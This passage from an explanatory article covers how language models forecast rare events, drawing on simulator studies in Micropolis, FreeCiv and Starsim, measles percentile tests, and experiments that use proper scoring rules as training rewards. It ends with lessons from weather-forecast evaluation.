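The base rate is a fairer standard than the constant 5%, because it doesn't depend on knowing the range of the true chances. By Lee and colleagues' figures for each model, 14 of the 24 beat the base rate in Micropolis, both on rare events and on events with a 5–95% chance. They can't have done this just by giving low probabilities, so they must have learned something useful from the reports. GPT-5.5 did best on the rare events, with an excess log score 61% lower than the base rate's.

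The models' main problem in FreeCiv was poor discrimination between likely and unlikely events, which makes forecasts too high for rare events and too low for common ones. On events with a 5–95% chance, no model's forecasts had a correlation above 0.27 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. Models also gave low probabilities to many events that were almost certain. The nine models that beat the base rate on rare events were those with the lowest forecasts overall, and all nine did worse than the base rate on the more likely events.

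When the base rate predicts better than a model, someone with good records of similar cases may do better to use those records, or at least to give them to the model. The result doesn't prove that the model reasons badly, because the base rate came from thousands of replays that the models weren't given.

### Reasoning effort, prompts and missing information

The models mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings. When Lee and colleagues raised the setting for seven of them on 200 FreeCiv questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than forecasting 50% every time. Those questions were about events with a 5–95% chance, so the effect of a higher setting on forecasts of rare events is unknown.

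How the questions were asked mattered more. In a test in Micropolis, eight models overestimated the probability of rare events by an average of 15 percentage points when each prompt contained one question, and by 7 when it contained 50. Some models also copied sample answers from the instructions. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 65%, one of those samples, to about a quarter of the questions asked one at a time. Anyone who tests a language model on rare events should therefore try several prompts and avoid sample answers far above the base rate.

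The third simulator, an epidemic model called Starsim, helps check whether missing information explains the language models' errors. Its reports contained everything needed to solve the standard epidemic equations, which track how many people are susceptible, infectious and recovered. The equations came within 2–12% of the true median number of new infections, and only 7 of the 24 language models forecast better than the equations did. In this case, most language models failed to make full use of the information they had.

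Starsim can run the same epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign, so it can also test forecasts that can't be checked in the real world. The models' forecasts got the general effect of the vaccine right. Of the 23 models that answered every question, 22 forecast the epidemic with vaccination better than they would have by reusing their forecasts for the one without it.

Models were worse at judging how much a piece of news should change a forecast. Lee and colleagues told the models one fact about later turns of each FreeCiv game, such as the start of a war, and asked them to update their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved in the right direction. But they changed their forecasts by an average of 17 percentage points, while the true probability changed by only about 7. Only 7 of the 24 models improved their average score by updating, so a forecaster that overreacts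 to news may do worse than one that ignores it.

### Measles and upper limits that are too low

Language models can also underestimate extremes. Lee and colleagues asked models for percentiles of quantities such as the number of cities captured in the strategy game FreeCiv. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time in FreeCiv forecasts made 150 turns ahead.

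The same problem appeared in forecasts of real US measles cases, for seasons starting between 1928 and 1962. On average across 28 models, the number of cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the forecast's 75th percentile 82% of the time, and every model's rate was above the 25% expected from calibrated forecasts. The models may have seen measles statistics in training, but that should have made the task easier.

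The measles test has 1,339 combinations of state and season, but they cover only 35 seasons and neighbouring states often have epidemics together, so it contains much less independent evidence than 1,339 separate cases would. A gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance. It may have arisen because models extrapolated from the start of each season. Before the vaccine, measles usually spread from autumn to spring, so such forecasts would be too low almost everywhere. If so, the test measures how models handle growth more than how well they forecast rare disasters.

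The same model could therefore overestimate the chance that a disaster happens and underestimate how large it would be. Lowering all its forecasts would fix the first error and make the second worse. Evaluators should test probability and severity separately. FRI planned to add questions about percentiles to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which would let evaluators do this with live events.

### Scoring rules as training rewards

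Developers can also use scoring rules to train forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions from news events, using five scores as the reward. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. Training then made the model more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

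All five scores are proper, so in theory each should train the model to output its actual probability estimate. The table shows the results on 965 new questions. The log score uses natural logarithms, and lower is better in every column except AUC-ROC.

| Reward | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
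| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta (2, 8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta (8, 8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Every reward improved the Brier score. The log reward gave the best log score and the Brier reward gave the best Brier score, but the differences between the two were small and varied when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points. A more stable finding was that the log reward made forecasts less erratic and the Brier reward helped the model draw more information from the evidence.

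The choice of reward probably matters more for rare events, but the study doesn't show which reward is best for them, because 28.5% of its test events happened. Suppose two answers to the same question are 0.1% and 2%, and the event doesn't happen. Their Brier rewards differ by only 0.0004. If the answers are 40% and 60% and the event happens, the rewards differ by 0.2, which is 500 times as much. With the log reward, the second difference is only about 21 times the first. A model trained with the Brier reward on a mixture of questions will therefore learn mainly from the ones with answers near 50%.

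Beta(2, 8) gives more weight to low probabilities, but it isn't designed for disasters either. Its weight peaks at 12.5% and falls to zero as the probability approaches zero. Turtel and colleagues also raised every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1%, so a lower forecast could not improve the model's score. A developer who wants good forecasts of one-in-a-thousand events would need a different weight, a lower floor and many more questions about rare events.

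### What carries over from weather forecasting

Weather centres save each forecast when they issue it, so anyone can score it later. This practice also works well for language models, whose archives should include the probability, the date, the exact model version, the prompt and any documents the model retrieved. These details matter because developers replace models quickly, and a good record for one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

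Fixed baselines are just as useful. The fall in the superforecasters' index shows how confusing a moving reference point can be. It would help to publish the adjusted score next to the index. Dominus also recommends publishing the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price it was shown. For disasters without a market, the evaluator could use the base rate from earlier years or an existing specialist forecast as the baseline.

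The rule of scoring every case also applies to language models if the evaluator writes the questions by a fixed procedure. For example, the evaluator could ask every month whether each of 150 countries will have a flood that displaces more than 10,000 people. Most answers would be no, but the questions would include countries where no such flood happened, and the choice of questions wouldn't depend on the news. ForecastBench's conflict questions already use templates this way.

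Similar cases are much harder to find among world events. A thousand map cells that each have a 2% chance of fire are much alike, but a coup, a dam failure and a bank run that each have a 2% chance may share nothing else. If 2% of the events in such a mixture happen, the forecaster's probabilities could still be far too low for coups and far too high for dam failures. Testing each kind of event separately would reveal this, but there may be only a handful of each in a decade.

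Old data are also less useful for testing language models than for testing weather models. Developers can keep certain years out of a weather model's training data and test it on them later, but removing every trace of 2020 from a language model's training text is very difficult.

Evaluators can check a language model's forecast of an unprecedented heatwave against a physics-based model, but wars and financial crises have no equally reliable equations. Epidemics are somewhere in between, since the number of people who can still be infected limits how far a disease can spread, but frightened people change their behaviour. Where a physical or epidemiological model exists, evaluators should use it as a baseline for the language model.
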